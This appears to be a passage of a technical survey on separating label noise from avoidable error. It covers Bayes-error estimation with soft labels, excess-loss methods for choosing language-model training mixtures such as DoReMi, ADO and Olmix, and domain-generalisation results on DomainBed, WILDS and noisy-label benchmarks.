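$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(\eta_i,\ 1-\eta_i).$$

The calculation doesn't use the inputs, which helps when medical records are confidential. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with at least 95% probability.

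Researchers often estimate $\eta_i$ as the share of annotators who chose that class. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the resulting estimate of the Bayes error is never too high on average. With one annotator, the share is always 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero however noisy the labels are. If the true probability is 70%, and the Bayes error therefore 30%, the estimate averages 21% with three annotators and about 25% with five. Domains with different numbers of annotators can therefore seem to differ in noise even when they are equally noisy.

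Ushio and colleagues show that with $m$ labels per input, this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ if no probability is close to 50%, and to $1/\sqrt m$ in the worst case. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with about 50 labels each, they lower the limit on the bias from 55.7 to 0.28 percentage points. However, they assume that the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 is at most 0.05%. Since an estimate can't be negative, that assumption alone means it can't be more than 0.05 points too low.

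Ishida and colleagues can remove the bias if they also know which class is more likely for each input. But that is the same as knowing the best possible classifier's answers, which developers usually don't have.

Repeated labels also have to come from the same process as the labels used to measure the model's risk. Ishida and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into several two-class tasks and found that a strong image model had a lower error than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. The original labels came from searches for full-size images, which people then checked. The estimate used labels from later annotators, who saw only tiny versions of the images and so disagreed more. The model's error on labels drawn from these later annotators was equal to the estimate or slightly higher.

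They collected new labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and avoided this problem by testing on those same labels. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48% and their model's error was 3.85%, so only about a tenth of its error seemed avoidable.

Ushio and colleagues try to correct soft labels that come from a different process, using one ordinary label per example. They sort the examples by soft label, then replace the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels, a method called *isotonic calibration*. They prove that the resulting estimate of the Bayes error approaches the true value as the number of examples grows, provided the original soft labels rank the examples correctly.

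Calibrated soft labels aren't enough to estimate the Bayes error accurately. If two equally common classes never overlap, the Bayes error is zero. Soft labels of 50% for every example would be perfectly calibrated, because half the examples belong to each class, but they would give an estimated Bayes error of 50%.

The same problem affects both papers' estimates for decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Ishida and colleagues converted each submission's average review score into a probability of acceptance, and estimated a Bayes error of 6.8% for 2017 and 9.6% for 2022. These figures estimate the lowest error rate achievable when predicting decisions from the scores alone. Someone who also read the submissions might do better, so the increase could mean that decisions became less predictable or that the scores became less informative.

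Since nobody knows the true Bayes error of real data, Ushio and colleagues also added known amounts of label noise to six datasets and checked whether the estimates rose by the right amount. Of the ten methods they compared, isotonic calibration was among the best three on five datasets. Platt scaling, another common method, was among the best three on all six, although they have no proof that it should work.

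Researchers can collect more labels when people judge an image or a text, but not when the label is a single event. For example, nobody can observe more than once whether a patient survives a particular hospital stay. Asking several doctors to predict the outcome would measure their disagreement, and they might know things that the model's inputs leave out.

The table lists what each observation suggests about a domain with a high risk, and what else could explain it:

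| Observation | Likely cause | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The domain's own model has a lower held-out loss than the shared model | The shared model underfits the domain | The domain's own model relies on a spurious feature |
| The shared model has a lower held-out loss than the domain's own model | The domain has too little data, so its reference is too high | Chance, if the test set is small |
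| Training loss is near zero but held-out loss is high | The model has memorised labels | The training and held-out data come from different distributions |
| Held-out loss keeps falling as the domain gets more data | Underfitting from a lack of data | None for the fall itself, but some of the remaining loss may be noise |
| Held-out loss stops falling with more data but drops with a richer model | The first model class was too weak | The richer model uses a spurious feature |
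| Neither more data nor richer models reduce the loss | Noise | A pattern that none of the models can learn |
| A new input reduces the loss | Noise, given the old inputs | The old inputs contained the same information in a form the model couldn't use |
| Independent labels for the same input disagree | Noise | The annotators saw less than the people who made the original labels |
| Independent labels agree, but the loss is high | Underfitting | The annotators saw information that the model doesn't have |

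## Excess loss in language-model training mixtures

Developers of large language models have to decide how much of the training data should come from each source, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Several methods do this by comparing the model's losses on each source, so they need an estimate of how much of each loss is noise.

### Why raw loss misleads

A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the log loss on the token that came next. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains, the expected loss splits exactly into the Bayes risk and a reducible error. For a model $q$ and a domain $e$ with true next-token probabilities $p_e$,

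$$R_e(q) = H_e + \mathrm{KL}(p_e \,\|\, q).$$

The Bayes risk here is the entropy $H_e$, which measures how unpredictable the next token is given the preceding text. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

Suppose the next token in source A is always one of eight equally likely tokens, and the next token in source B is always one of two. The entropies are then 3 bits and 1 bit. The model correctly assigns each possible token in A a probability of 1/8. In B it assigns each of the two possible tokens only 1/4, and the remaining 1/2 to tokens that never occur.

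| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Entropy | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Excess loss | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Ranking the sources by loss would send more training data to A, where the model has nothing left to learn, while ranking them by excess loss would send it to B. But developers don't know the entropies, so they have to estimate excess loss from a reference model's losses. If the reference model had a loss of 3 bits on A and 2.5 on B, the estimated excess losses would be 0 and −0.5, and A would again seem to need more data.

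### A baseline for each topic

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren, Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem with Yelp restaurant reviews and newswire text. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, compared with 43 for a model trained on 10% reviews and 90% news.

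Topic CVaR (conditional value at risk) trains a language model for the worst mixture of topics, with a limit on how far each topic's weight can exceed its share of the text. A clustering algorithm first sorts the sentences into ten topics. For each topic, the method fits a *bigram* model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone, and subtracts the bigram model's average loss from the main model's. Training then gives the topics with the largest differences as much weight as the limit allows. Suppose three topics supply 10%, 20% and 70% of the text, and no topic may count for more than five times its share. If the 10% topic has the largest difference and the 20% topic the next largest, each gets half the weight and the 70% topic gets none. In practice, every topic keeps at least a tenth of its normal weight.

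This method treats whatever a bigram model can't predict as noise. That greatly overstates the noise, but Oren and colleagues note that the baselines can be wrong as long as they are all off by the same amount. The errors may differ between topics, however, because a bigram model does especially badly on sentences whose endings depend on their beginnings. A topic with many such sentences would get too high a baseline and too little training.

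When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the baselines, training focused almost entirely on news, which has higher entropy, and the model did worse on reviews.

### DoReMi

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) replace the bigram models with a neural network and use worst-case training only to choose a data mixture. They first train a small reference model on a default mixture. They then train a *proxy* model of the same size, drawing equally from all domains and adjusting the domains' weights during training. The weights, averaged over all training steps, become the sampling proportions for a much larger model.

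At each step of proxy training, the method computes the average clipped excess loss $\lambda_e$ over the tokens from each domain and updates the domain's weight $w_e$:

$$\lambda_e = \operatorname{mean}\left[\max(\ell_{\text{proxy}} - \ell_{\text{ref}},\ 0)\right], \qquad w_e \leftarrow \frac{w_e\, e^{\eta\lambda_e}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta\lambda_j}}.$$

They set the step size $\eta$ to 1 and mix 0.1% of a uniform distribution into the updated weights, so no domain's weight falls to zero. If two domains start with equal weights and have clipped excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, their new weights are about 0.60 and 0.40. The reference losses don't depend on the proxy's parameters, so they affect only the domain weights, not the direction of each example's gradient.

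The main experiment used The Pile, a public dataset with 22 domains. Reweighting the domains with reference and proxy models of 280 million parameters raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, from 11% to 61% and lowered the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture averaged 26.6% accuracy on five language tasks, compared with 20.0% for one trained on the default mixture, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one.

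Xie, Pham and colleagues also tested the two parts of the excess loss separately, using 280-million-parameter models. Average loss across the domains was 2.32 with the default mixture and 2.13 with DoReMi. It was 2.62 when the weights followed the proxy's raw loss, and 4.18 when they favoured the domains with the lowest reference loss. Subtracting the reference loss therefore made a large difference in this experiment.

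The 8-billion-parameter model's loss fell in all 22 domains, including those that supplied less data than before. Xie, Pham and colleagues explain how this can happen with three artificial domains, each of which produces one of three words at random. One domain always produces the same word, another has probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the last is uniform. The learner begins by assuming equal probabilities, and this assumption counts as one observation. After $n$ examples, its expected squared error is

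$$\frac{nH + \Delta}{(n+1)^2},$$

where $H$ measures the randomness of the words and $\Delta$ is the squared error of the initial assumption. With 10 examples from each domain, the errors are about 0.006, 0.040 and 0.055. With 11, 19 and 0 examples, they fall to 0.005, 0.022 and 0.

The uniform domain needs no data only because the learner's initial assumption about it is exactly right. A noisy domain with different probabilities could need more examples than a predictable one, so high entropy alone doesn't justify giving a domain less data.

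### How the reference changes the weights

DoReMi treats the reference model's loss as unavoidable. If the default mixture contains little text from a domain, the reference may do badly there, and the proxy's excess loss will look small even though more data would help. The procedure can be repeated with a reference trained on the new domain weights. On the GLaM dataset, two rounds gave about the same accuracy as weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. But if the first round lowers a domain's weight, the second round's reference will be even weaker on that domain.

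A small reference also can't show what a larger model could learn. With reference and proxy models of 1 billion parameters, Pile-CC's share was 12% instead of 61%, and OpenWebText2, another web collection, got 33%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture averaged 22.4%, above the default but well below the 26.6% reached with the smaller proxy's mixture. Xie, Pham and colleagues suspect that their optimiser works less well for larger proxies. The weights can't simply reflect the noise in each domain, because that noise was the same in both runs.

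Clipping can distort the weights too. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.5 above the reference's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.5 below it on the rest. The average excess loss is zero, but clipping negative values to zero raises it to 0.25. Two models may well disagree more about unpredictable text. If they do, clipping restores some of the preference for noisy domains that subtracting the reference loss should remove.

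*ProMix* (2026), which chooses data mixtures for training robots by imitation, allows a domain's excess loss to be negative and rewards spreading the weight across domains. If $g_e$ is the excess loss of domain $e$ and $\tau$ is the strength of this reward, the best weights are proportional to $e^{g_e/\tau}$, so a single domain can't take all the weight. This limits the damage from one bad reference but doesn't correct the reference.

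Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, predicted the reference losses instead of training a reference model. They had cut LLaMA2-7B from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 billion and needed to choose data for further training. For each domain, they fitted a curve to the losses of LLaMA2 models of different sizes to predict the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. When they kept the original data proportions, the smaller model's loss ended up below the reference on code from GitHub but well above it on C4, a collection of web pages. Their method therefore samples more from domains where the loss is still above the reference. It treats everything that the hypothetical model would fail to learn as noise, so a domain that has passed its reference gets no extra weight even if the model could still improve there.

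### Reading noise from a scaling law

A *scaling law* describes how a model's loss falls as developers increase its size or its training data. A common form, known as the Chinchilla law, is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so researchers often call it the irreducible loss.

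Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, fit a simpler curve to each domain while the model is training, and use it to adjust the mixture. Their method, ADO, predicts that after $n$ examples the loss in domain $e$ will be $\varepsilon_e + \beta_e n^{-\alpha_e}$, and treats the constant $\varepsilon_e$ as noise. The rate at which the loss falls is then

$$-\frac{dL_e}{dn} = \frac{1}{n}\,\alpha_e\,(L_e - \varepsilon_e).$$

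ADO favours domains where this rate is high. It also accounts for each domain's size and its share of recent training data, because text from other domains can make a domain's loss fall quickly.

An error in the constant does less harm here than in a method that uses the reducible loss $L_e - \varepsilon_e$ alone. In the previous section, two learning curves with constants of 0 and 0.10 were almost the same between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. At 10,000, their reducible losses are 0.238 and 0.138, but multiplying by $\alpha_e$ gives 0.024 and 0.022. The curves have nearly the same slope there, and ADO needs only the slope. The slope can still be misleading if a domain's loss has levelled off for some reason other than noise. Jiang and colleagues found that their curves overestimated the final loss in every domain, probably because their formula leaves out the smaller updates towards the end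 of training.

Fitted constants also depend on the training mixture, whereas the entropy of a text doesn't. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines the irreducible error on a dataset as the lowest loss that a model trained on a specific other dataset can reach. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) likewise makes the constant for a target domain depend on the training proportions. In about 700 training runs for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the estimated constant was highest for ordinary web text alone and lowest when a third of the data was rephrased text.

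*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) gives one reason why a model's loss on a domain may level off higher when it trains on a broad corpus than when it trains on that domain alone. A model of limited size can't learn everything in the broad corpus. A constant fitted to such a model's losses therefore includes some underfitting, and a method that subtracts it will underestimate how much the model could improve.

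### Comparisons with simple mixtures

In DoReMi's main experiment, the baseline was The Pile's default mixture, which its creators had chosen by judgement. Jiang and colleagues added two simpler alternatives: equal shares for all domains, and natural proportions, in which each domain's share matches its number of tokens. They trained models on The Pile and measured average accuracy on seven tasks:

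| Mixture | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 45.7% | 55.7% |
| Natural proportions | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| DoReMi | 45.5% | 57.5% |
| ADO | 47.0% | 59.0% |

DoReMi did worse than natural proportions at both sizes, and ADO did only slightly better. The comparison may be unfair to DoReMi, because Jiang and colleagues took its weights from an earlier paper instead of computing them for their own models.

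Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, did run the whole DoReMi procedure. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a cleaned dataset of web pages, books, code and other text. The table shows the perplexity with equal shares and how much each method changed it, so negative changes are improvements:

| Sources | Equal shares | DoReMi | Aioli |
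|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| arXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi did better than equal shares in three of the six cases, by less than half a point each time, and much worse in two. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that its update rule implicitly assumes text from one source helps only with that source. Their method, Aioli, repeatedly measures during training how text from each source changes the loss on every other source.

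The measure used, average perplexity, also gives more weight to high-entropy sources, even when excess loss rises by the same amount. Raising the loss from 3.0 to 3.1 adds about 2.1 to the perplexity, while raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 adds only 0.3. DoReMi is designed to reduce the worst excess loss, so the table measures its practical value rather than whether it achieves that aim.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 Medium model trained on SlimPajama averaged 35.4% on nine tasks with equal domain shares and 36.5% with DoReMi. A method that adjusts the weights by the current loss reached 37.2%, and the paper's own method, DoGraph, reached 37.9%. *DataFlex* (2026) compared DoReMi with natural proportions and with ODM, a method that favours high-loss domains without subtracting a reference. With 30 billion tokens,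 both methods lowered overall perplexity relative to natural proportions, ODM more than DoReMi. ODM also did best in six of the seven domains. DoReMi had the highest score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but at 25.97% it was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Another objection is how much computation DoReMi needs. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) compared methods on 1-billion-parameter models trained on 150 billion tokens. Its search for weights did better than DoReMi's with less than 1/87 of the computation. DoReMi's weights also fluctuated widely during the search.

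In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give high-loss domains *less* weight, the opposite of worst-case training. Their method, LARE, leaves the data mixture unchanged and multiplies each domain's loss by a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{L_e}$, where $L_e$ is the domain's current loss. They derive this rule from a model of randomly flipped labels, in which more noise raises both the lowest achievable loss and the random variation in the training updates. They would prefer to use the lowest achievable loss, but it is unknown, so they use the current loss instead.

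In the example with sources A and B, LARE would correctly give B's loss more weight than A's, by a factor of about 1.2. But it would do the same if A's loss were high because of underfitting. *DomainPilot* (2026) similarly notes that a single example can have high loss because it is new to the model, noisy, from a difficult domain or short.

LARE still raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 7.8 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 240 billion tokens of general knowledge, mathematics and code. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 46.8%. However, in a smaller experiment with only knowledge and mathematics, doubling the weight on mathematics raised the GSM8K score from 27.7% to 38.6%, close to LARE's 39.8%. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving mathematics more weight, whether or not the losses measured noise.

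### What developers use now

A common approach today is to try many mixtures on small models and predict which will work best, without estimating each source's noise. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the version used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They chose this approach over DoReMi and similar methods partly because they had doubts about those methods' update rules, and partly because trying fixed mixtures is simpler.

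For $m$ domains, they recommend training at least $3(m+1)$ small models, each on a different mixture, which means 75 models for 24 domains. Each one has 30 million parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens. They then fit a formula for the loss on each test task $i$ as a function of the mixture $p$:

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i^\top p).$$

The final mixture minimises the average predicted loss over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. A penalty keeps it close to natural proportions, and a limit prevents too much repetition of small domains.

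The constant $c_i$ can include noise in the task, but it adds the same amount to the prediction for every mixture. Once the formula is fitted, the constants don't affect which mixture is best. Chen, Murray and colleagues compare different mixtures on the same tasks, so they don't have to decide whether a high loss on one source means the same as a high loss on another.

This depends on the mixtures ranking in roughly the same order for small models as for large ones. The rank correlation between models with 30 million and 1 billion parameters was about 0.90, but only 0.73 when the small models had 1 million. In a test with 64 domains, models with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens did up to 12% better on the tasks than with natural proportions. However, developers have to choose the tasks in advance, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a mixture chosen this way may suit those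 tasks better than others.

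## Results on benchmarks and noisy data

In the small examples, the choice of method could determine which inputs a model used and change its risk severalfold. On benchmarks of real images, V-REx, IRM and ERM usually score within a few percentage points of one another. Few of these benchmarks record how noisy each domain's labels are, so we can't tell from similar scores whether unequal noise was absent or had little effect.

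### Average accuracy on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a suite for comparing domain-generalisation methods, in 2020. It trains a model on all but one of a dataset's domains and tests it on the remaining one, repeating this for each domain. They found no method that reliably beat ERM.

Eastwood and colleagues later added their quantile-based method, EQRM. VLCS combines four photo collections, PACS mixes photos with paintings, cartoons and sketches, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photos. OfficeHome and DomainNet show objects in several visual styles.

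| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 83.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 33.9% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 76.7% | 84.4% | 66.0% | 43.2% | 33.3% | 60.7% |
| V-REx | 78.3% | 84.9% | 66.4% | 46.4% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
| EQRM | 77.8% | 86.5% | 67.5% | 47.8% | 41.0% | 64.1% |

(Eastwood and colleagues print an average of 60.9% for group DRO, but its five scores average 60.7%.)

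V-REx's lower average comes entirely from DomainNet. On the other four datasets it averages 69.0%, compared with 68.9% for ERM. DomainNet ranges from photographs to quick drawings, so V-REx may have given up accuracy on easy styles to match its risk on hard ones. But IRM lost almost as much, and it doesn't compare the sizes of the risks. Both methods' DomainNet scores also have margins of nearly 3 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM, so unstable training is another possible cause.

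### Better training and larger models

The choice of network has affected accuracy more than the choice of penalty. In an early experiment on PACS, Krueger and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image network, and scored 70.6% with ERM and 71.1% with V-REx. With the larger network in DomainBed, both methods scored about 85%.

Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) compared more recent methods in *Noise-Aware Generalization*. On VLCS, ERM scored 84.6% in unseen domains and V-REx scored 84.4%. The best method without a noise filter was SAGM+SWAD, which looks for parameters around which the loss changes little and averages them over part of training. It scored 87.7%. ERM++, which keeps the ERM objective but improves the starting point and other training details, scored 86.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the DomainBed table because the training setups differ.

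Most of these experiments used ResNet-50, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Much larger models that handle both images and text can score higher on VLCS and OfficeHome, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that this is largely because those models were trained on the test images. Wang and colleagues consider this problem much smaller on TerraIncognita, where some of their ResNet-50 models beat GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, by up to 15 percentage points.

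Such overlap can also make a domain's test risk low even when its labels are noisy, just as memorisation does for training risks.

### Risks at different wildlife cameras

DomainBed's datasets have only four or six domains each, too few to study how a model's risk varies between them. Eastwood and colleagues therefore used two datasets from WILDS, a collection built around real differences between training and test data. One of them, iWildCam, has photos of 182 animal species. Each camera is a domain, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The table gives the average risk over the test cameras and how the risk was distributed:

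| Method | Average | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO had a higher risk than ERM even at the worst test camera. A noisy training camera could have caused this if its risk stayed the highest, so that training focused on it and neglected the other cameras. But group DRO could also have overfitted a camera with few photos, and the test risks don't show which happened.

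EQRM did better than ERM both on average and at the difficult cameras, although its objective doesn't target the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that WILDS's designers chose harder domains for testing.

ERM's risk ranged from 0.015 at the easiest camera to 5.25 at the hardest. A camera can have a low risk because it nearly always photographs the same common animal. A high risk can come from an unfamiliar background, rare species, blurred night photos or wrong labels, only some of which are noise.

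Comparing two models does, however, limit how much of the risk can be noise. EQRM with $\alpha = 0.99$ had a risk of at most 3.55 at every test camera, including the one where ERM's risk was 5.25. At least 1.70 of ERM's risk on that camera's photos was therefore avoidable. The remaining 3.55 could be noise, underfitting or both. Researchers could find out by asking several experts to label the same photos, or by training a model on some of that camera's images.

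The other WILDS dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, has 43,793 test domains with an average of 3.6 molecules each. ERM had the lowest average risk, 0.051, compared with 0.053 for EQRM with $\alpha = 0.99$, but ERM's worst risk was 16.04, compared with 7.16 for EQRM. With so few molecules per domain, chance alone produces large differences in measured risk. If every domain had the same true risk and 3.6 molecules, the standard deviation of the measured risks would still be about half that of the losses on individual molecules.

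### When noise and covariate shift occur together

Krueger and colleagues tested REx on simulated robots, where covariate shift and unequal noise both arise naturally. The robots learn by trial and error, so they reach different states in each domain, and their rewards may be harder to predict in some states than in others.

The robot received noisy measurements of its state, plus a noise-free copy of one or two state variables multiplied by a constant. The constant was 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 3 in the test domain. The model learned features by predicting the next three rewards from the robot's next three actions. The copy was more informative than the noisy measurements, but its relation to the reward changed between domains.

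Krueger and colleagues chose the penalty settings on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, and then tested the methods on two others, walking and spinning an object with a finger. REx beat both IRM and ERM on average over ten runs of each task. They conclude that REx's robustness to covariate shift outweighed the harm from unequal noise.

Equal risks alone don't explain this success. Suppose a model estimates a state $s$ by multiplying its copy by 2/3. Its estimates are $2s/3$ and $4s/3$ in the two training domains, so the error is $s/3$ in both. If $s$ has the same distribution in both, the risks are equal and the V-REx penalty doesn't discourage using the copy. But in the test domain the estimate is $2s$, and the error is three times as large. The real tasks are more complicated, and Krueger and colleagues didn't measure the noise in each domain, so we can't tell from the experiment how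 much unequal noise REx tolerates.

In another experiment, ERM, IRM and REx were trained to predict whether a company's value would rise in the following year, using 37 financial indicators for several thousand companies. Each year from 2014 to 2018 was a domain. Over 20 combinations of training, validation and test years, ERM averaged 54.6% accuracy, IRM 55.3% and REx 55.5%. The differences weren't statistically significant. All three methods did little better than guessing, so either the indicators carry little information about future value or they carry more and none of the methods learned to use it.

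### Adding the same noise to every domain

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) controlled the noise by changing a random share of the training labels. They used the same share in every domain, so their experiments test whether a method copes with noise, but not with noise that differs between domains.

Even uniform noise can make ERM rely more on spurious features. Suppose there are 1,000 photos of birds, and the background indicates the correct label in 99% of them. A model that recognises the birds perfectly has nothing to memorise, while one that uses the background must memorise 10 exceptions. If a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, the first model must memorise 250 labels and the second about 255. In general, with $n$ examples, a background that is right with probability $\gamma$ and a flip rate of $\eta$, the difference is

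$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

Noise therefore halves the advantage of recognising the bird, from 10 examples to 5. This matters because training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising examples makes the weights larger. If recognising the background takes smaller weights than recognising the bird to begin with, enough noise can lead the model to rely on the background instead. Qiao and Low prove this for a linear model with more parameters than examples.

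V-REx and IRM may resist memorisation because memorising a label in one domain lowers the risk only in that domain. Once that risk is far enough below the average, V-REx pushes it back up, while IRMv1's penalty discourages very confident predictions. On Colored MNIST, both methods beat ERM by a growing margin as the noise increased. With 25% noise, they still hadn't memorised many wrong labels after 20,000 training steps, but ERM and group DRO had.

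This advantage didn't carry over to real images. Waterbirds contains waterbirds and landbirds on land or water backgrounds, and CelebA contains faces labelled by hair colour, which is related to gender. In the standard versions, each combination of label and background or gender is a domain. The versions marked "+" have only two domains, each a mixture of all the combinations. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination, first with the original labels and then with 10% of them changed:

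| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds+ | CelebA | CelebA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7%, 61.4% | 81.5%, 64.6% | 88.1%, 63.1% | 71.7%, 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 84.9%, 61.9% | 82.6%, 65.6% | 87.6%, 63.0% | 71.9%, 61.7% |
| IRM | 87.0%, 58.8% | 78.5%, 63.3% | 88.0%, 59.3% | 75.4%, 62.4% |
| V-REx | 87.4%, 59.2% | 78.3%, 66.6% | 89.3%, 60.2% | 73.9%, 69.9% |

With the changed labels, V-REx was better than ERM on both "+" versions and worse on both standard ones. Its average lead across all four was less than half a point, with or without the added noise.

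On four DomainBed datasets, noise lowered every method's accuracy by a similar amount. Raising the noise from 10% to 25% on PACS lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 74.7% for group DRO, from 80.4% to 71.0% for IRM and from 81.4% to 73.5% for V-REx. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, was the most accurate method, followed closely by ERM.

Uniform label flips also reduce the variance in risk across domains, which V-REx penalizes. With two classes and a flip rate of $\eta$, a model whose error rate is $r$ on the original labels has an error rate of $\eta + (1-2\eta)r$ on the noisy labels. A flip rate of 25% therefore halves the gap between two domains' error rates and reduces the variance of those rates to a quarter.

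### Noise concentrated in particular domains

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Regularization Penalty Optimization for Addressing Data Quality Variance in OoD Algorithms*, did make the noise differ between domains. Their method, RPO, gives each domain its own IRM penalty and also limits how steeply the prediction can change with the input. For one input and squared error, the loss is

$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \sum_e \eta_e D_e^2 + \lambda\int \rho(x)\,f'(x)^2\,dx,$$

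where $D_e$ is IRMv1's derivative in domain $e$. Here $\eta_e$ is a penalty weight rather than a flip rate. The last term, called Lipschitz regularisation, uses a larger $\rho(x)$ where examples are scarce or noisy, so that the model fits them less closely.

Yu and colleagues divide the examples into groups and derive the best penalty weights for this simple case:

$$\eta_e \propto \frac{N_e}{\sum_k\left(\sigma_{e,k}/r_{e,k}\right)^{4/5}}.$$

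$N_e$ is the number of examples in the domain, $r_{e,k}$ is the share of them in group $k$, and $\sigma_{e,k}$ is the standard deviation of the noise in that group. Doubling the noise throughout a domain reduces its IRM penalty weight to about 57% of its former value.

RPO uses the same formula for classification, but without a proof that it is optimal. A test on Colored MNIST corrupted three of 30 combinations of domain and digit by removing some of the examples and flipping 30% of the remaining labels. When the poor data was concentrated in particular domains, RPO reached 64.3% accuracy. Replacing its domain-specific IRM penalties with a uniform one lowered accuracy to 39.8%, while making only the Lipschitz penalty uniform lowered it to 61.6%. When the poor data was concentrated in particular groups instead, making the IRM penalty uniform lowered accuracy only from 69.9% to 67.9%.

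These results support treating a poor domain differently, but the noisy examples were also the scarce ones, so the results don't isolate the effect of noise. RPO also did best on real photos of animals and vehicles with similar corruption, although its advantage over some competing methods wasn't significant.

The two regression datasets show how much the method's other parts contribute. On Cigar, which covers cigarette sales, ERM's mean squared error in the test domain fell from 29.85 to 6.90 when a uniform Lipschitz penalty replaced a standard penalty on the size of the weights. Adding a uniform IRM penalty lowered it only to 6.80, and RPO, which adapts the penalties, reached 4.35. On Wage, however, the errors in the same order were 64.33, 34.95, 34.93 and 2.82, so most of the improvement came from adapting the penalties.

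RPO estimates the noise by first training an extra model and measuring its average error in each domain and group. This error also includes any underfitting. Cases U and N from the first section had the same risks, 0.01 in domain A and 0.81 in domain B. With one group per domain and equal amounts of data, RPO would therefore make B's IRM penalty weight about 5.8 times smaller than A's in both cases, although only case N has noisy labels.

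### Unequal noise in an existing benchmark

VLCS has unequal noise without anyone adding it. Wang and colleagues counted noisy examples in its four photo collections, most of which show more than one of the five categories. A street photo labelled "person", for instance, may also contain a car. The table combines their counts with accuracies from Krueger and colleagues' early experiments using AlexNet, in which each collection in turn was the test domain:

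| Collection | Images | Share noisy | ERM accuracy | V-REx accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1,415 | 0.1% | 94.8% | 96.7% |
| VOC2007 | 3,376 | 14% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| SUN09 | 3,286 | 43% | 61.9% | 63.7% |
| LabelMe | 2,659 | 60% | 60.6% | 60.4% |

Accuracy is lower on noisier collections. But the noisy collections also have harder images, with small or incomplete objects and street scenes, while most of Caltech's images of people are profile photos. Part of the accuracy gap may therefore be avoidable. The share of noisy images also isn't the Bayes error, since a model might learn which of two visible objects the annotators usually chose. Krueger and colleagues used the test results to choose their settings, so V-REx's lead here is weak evidence that it generalises better.

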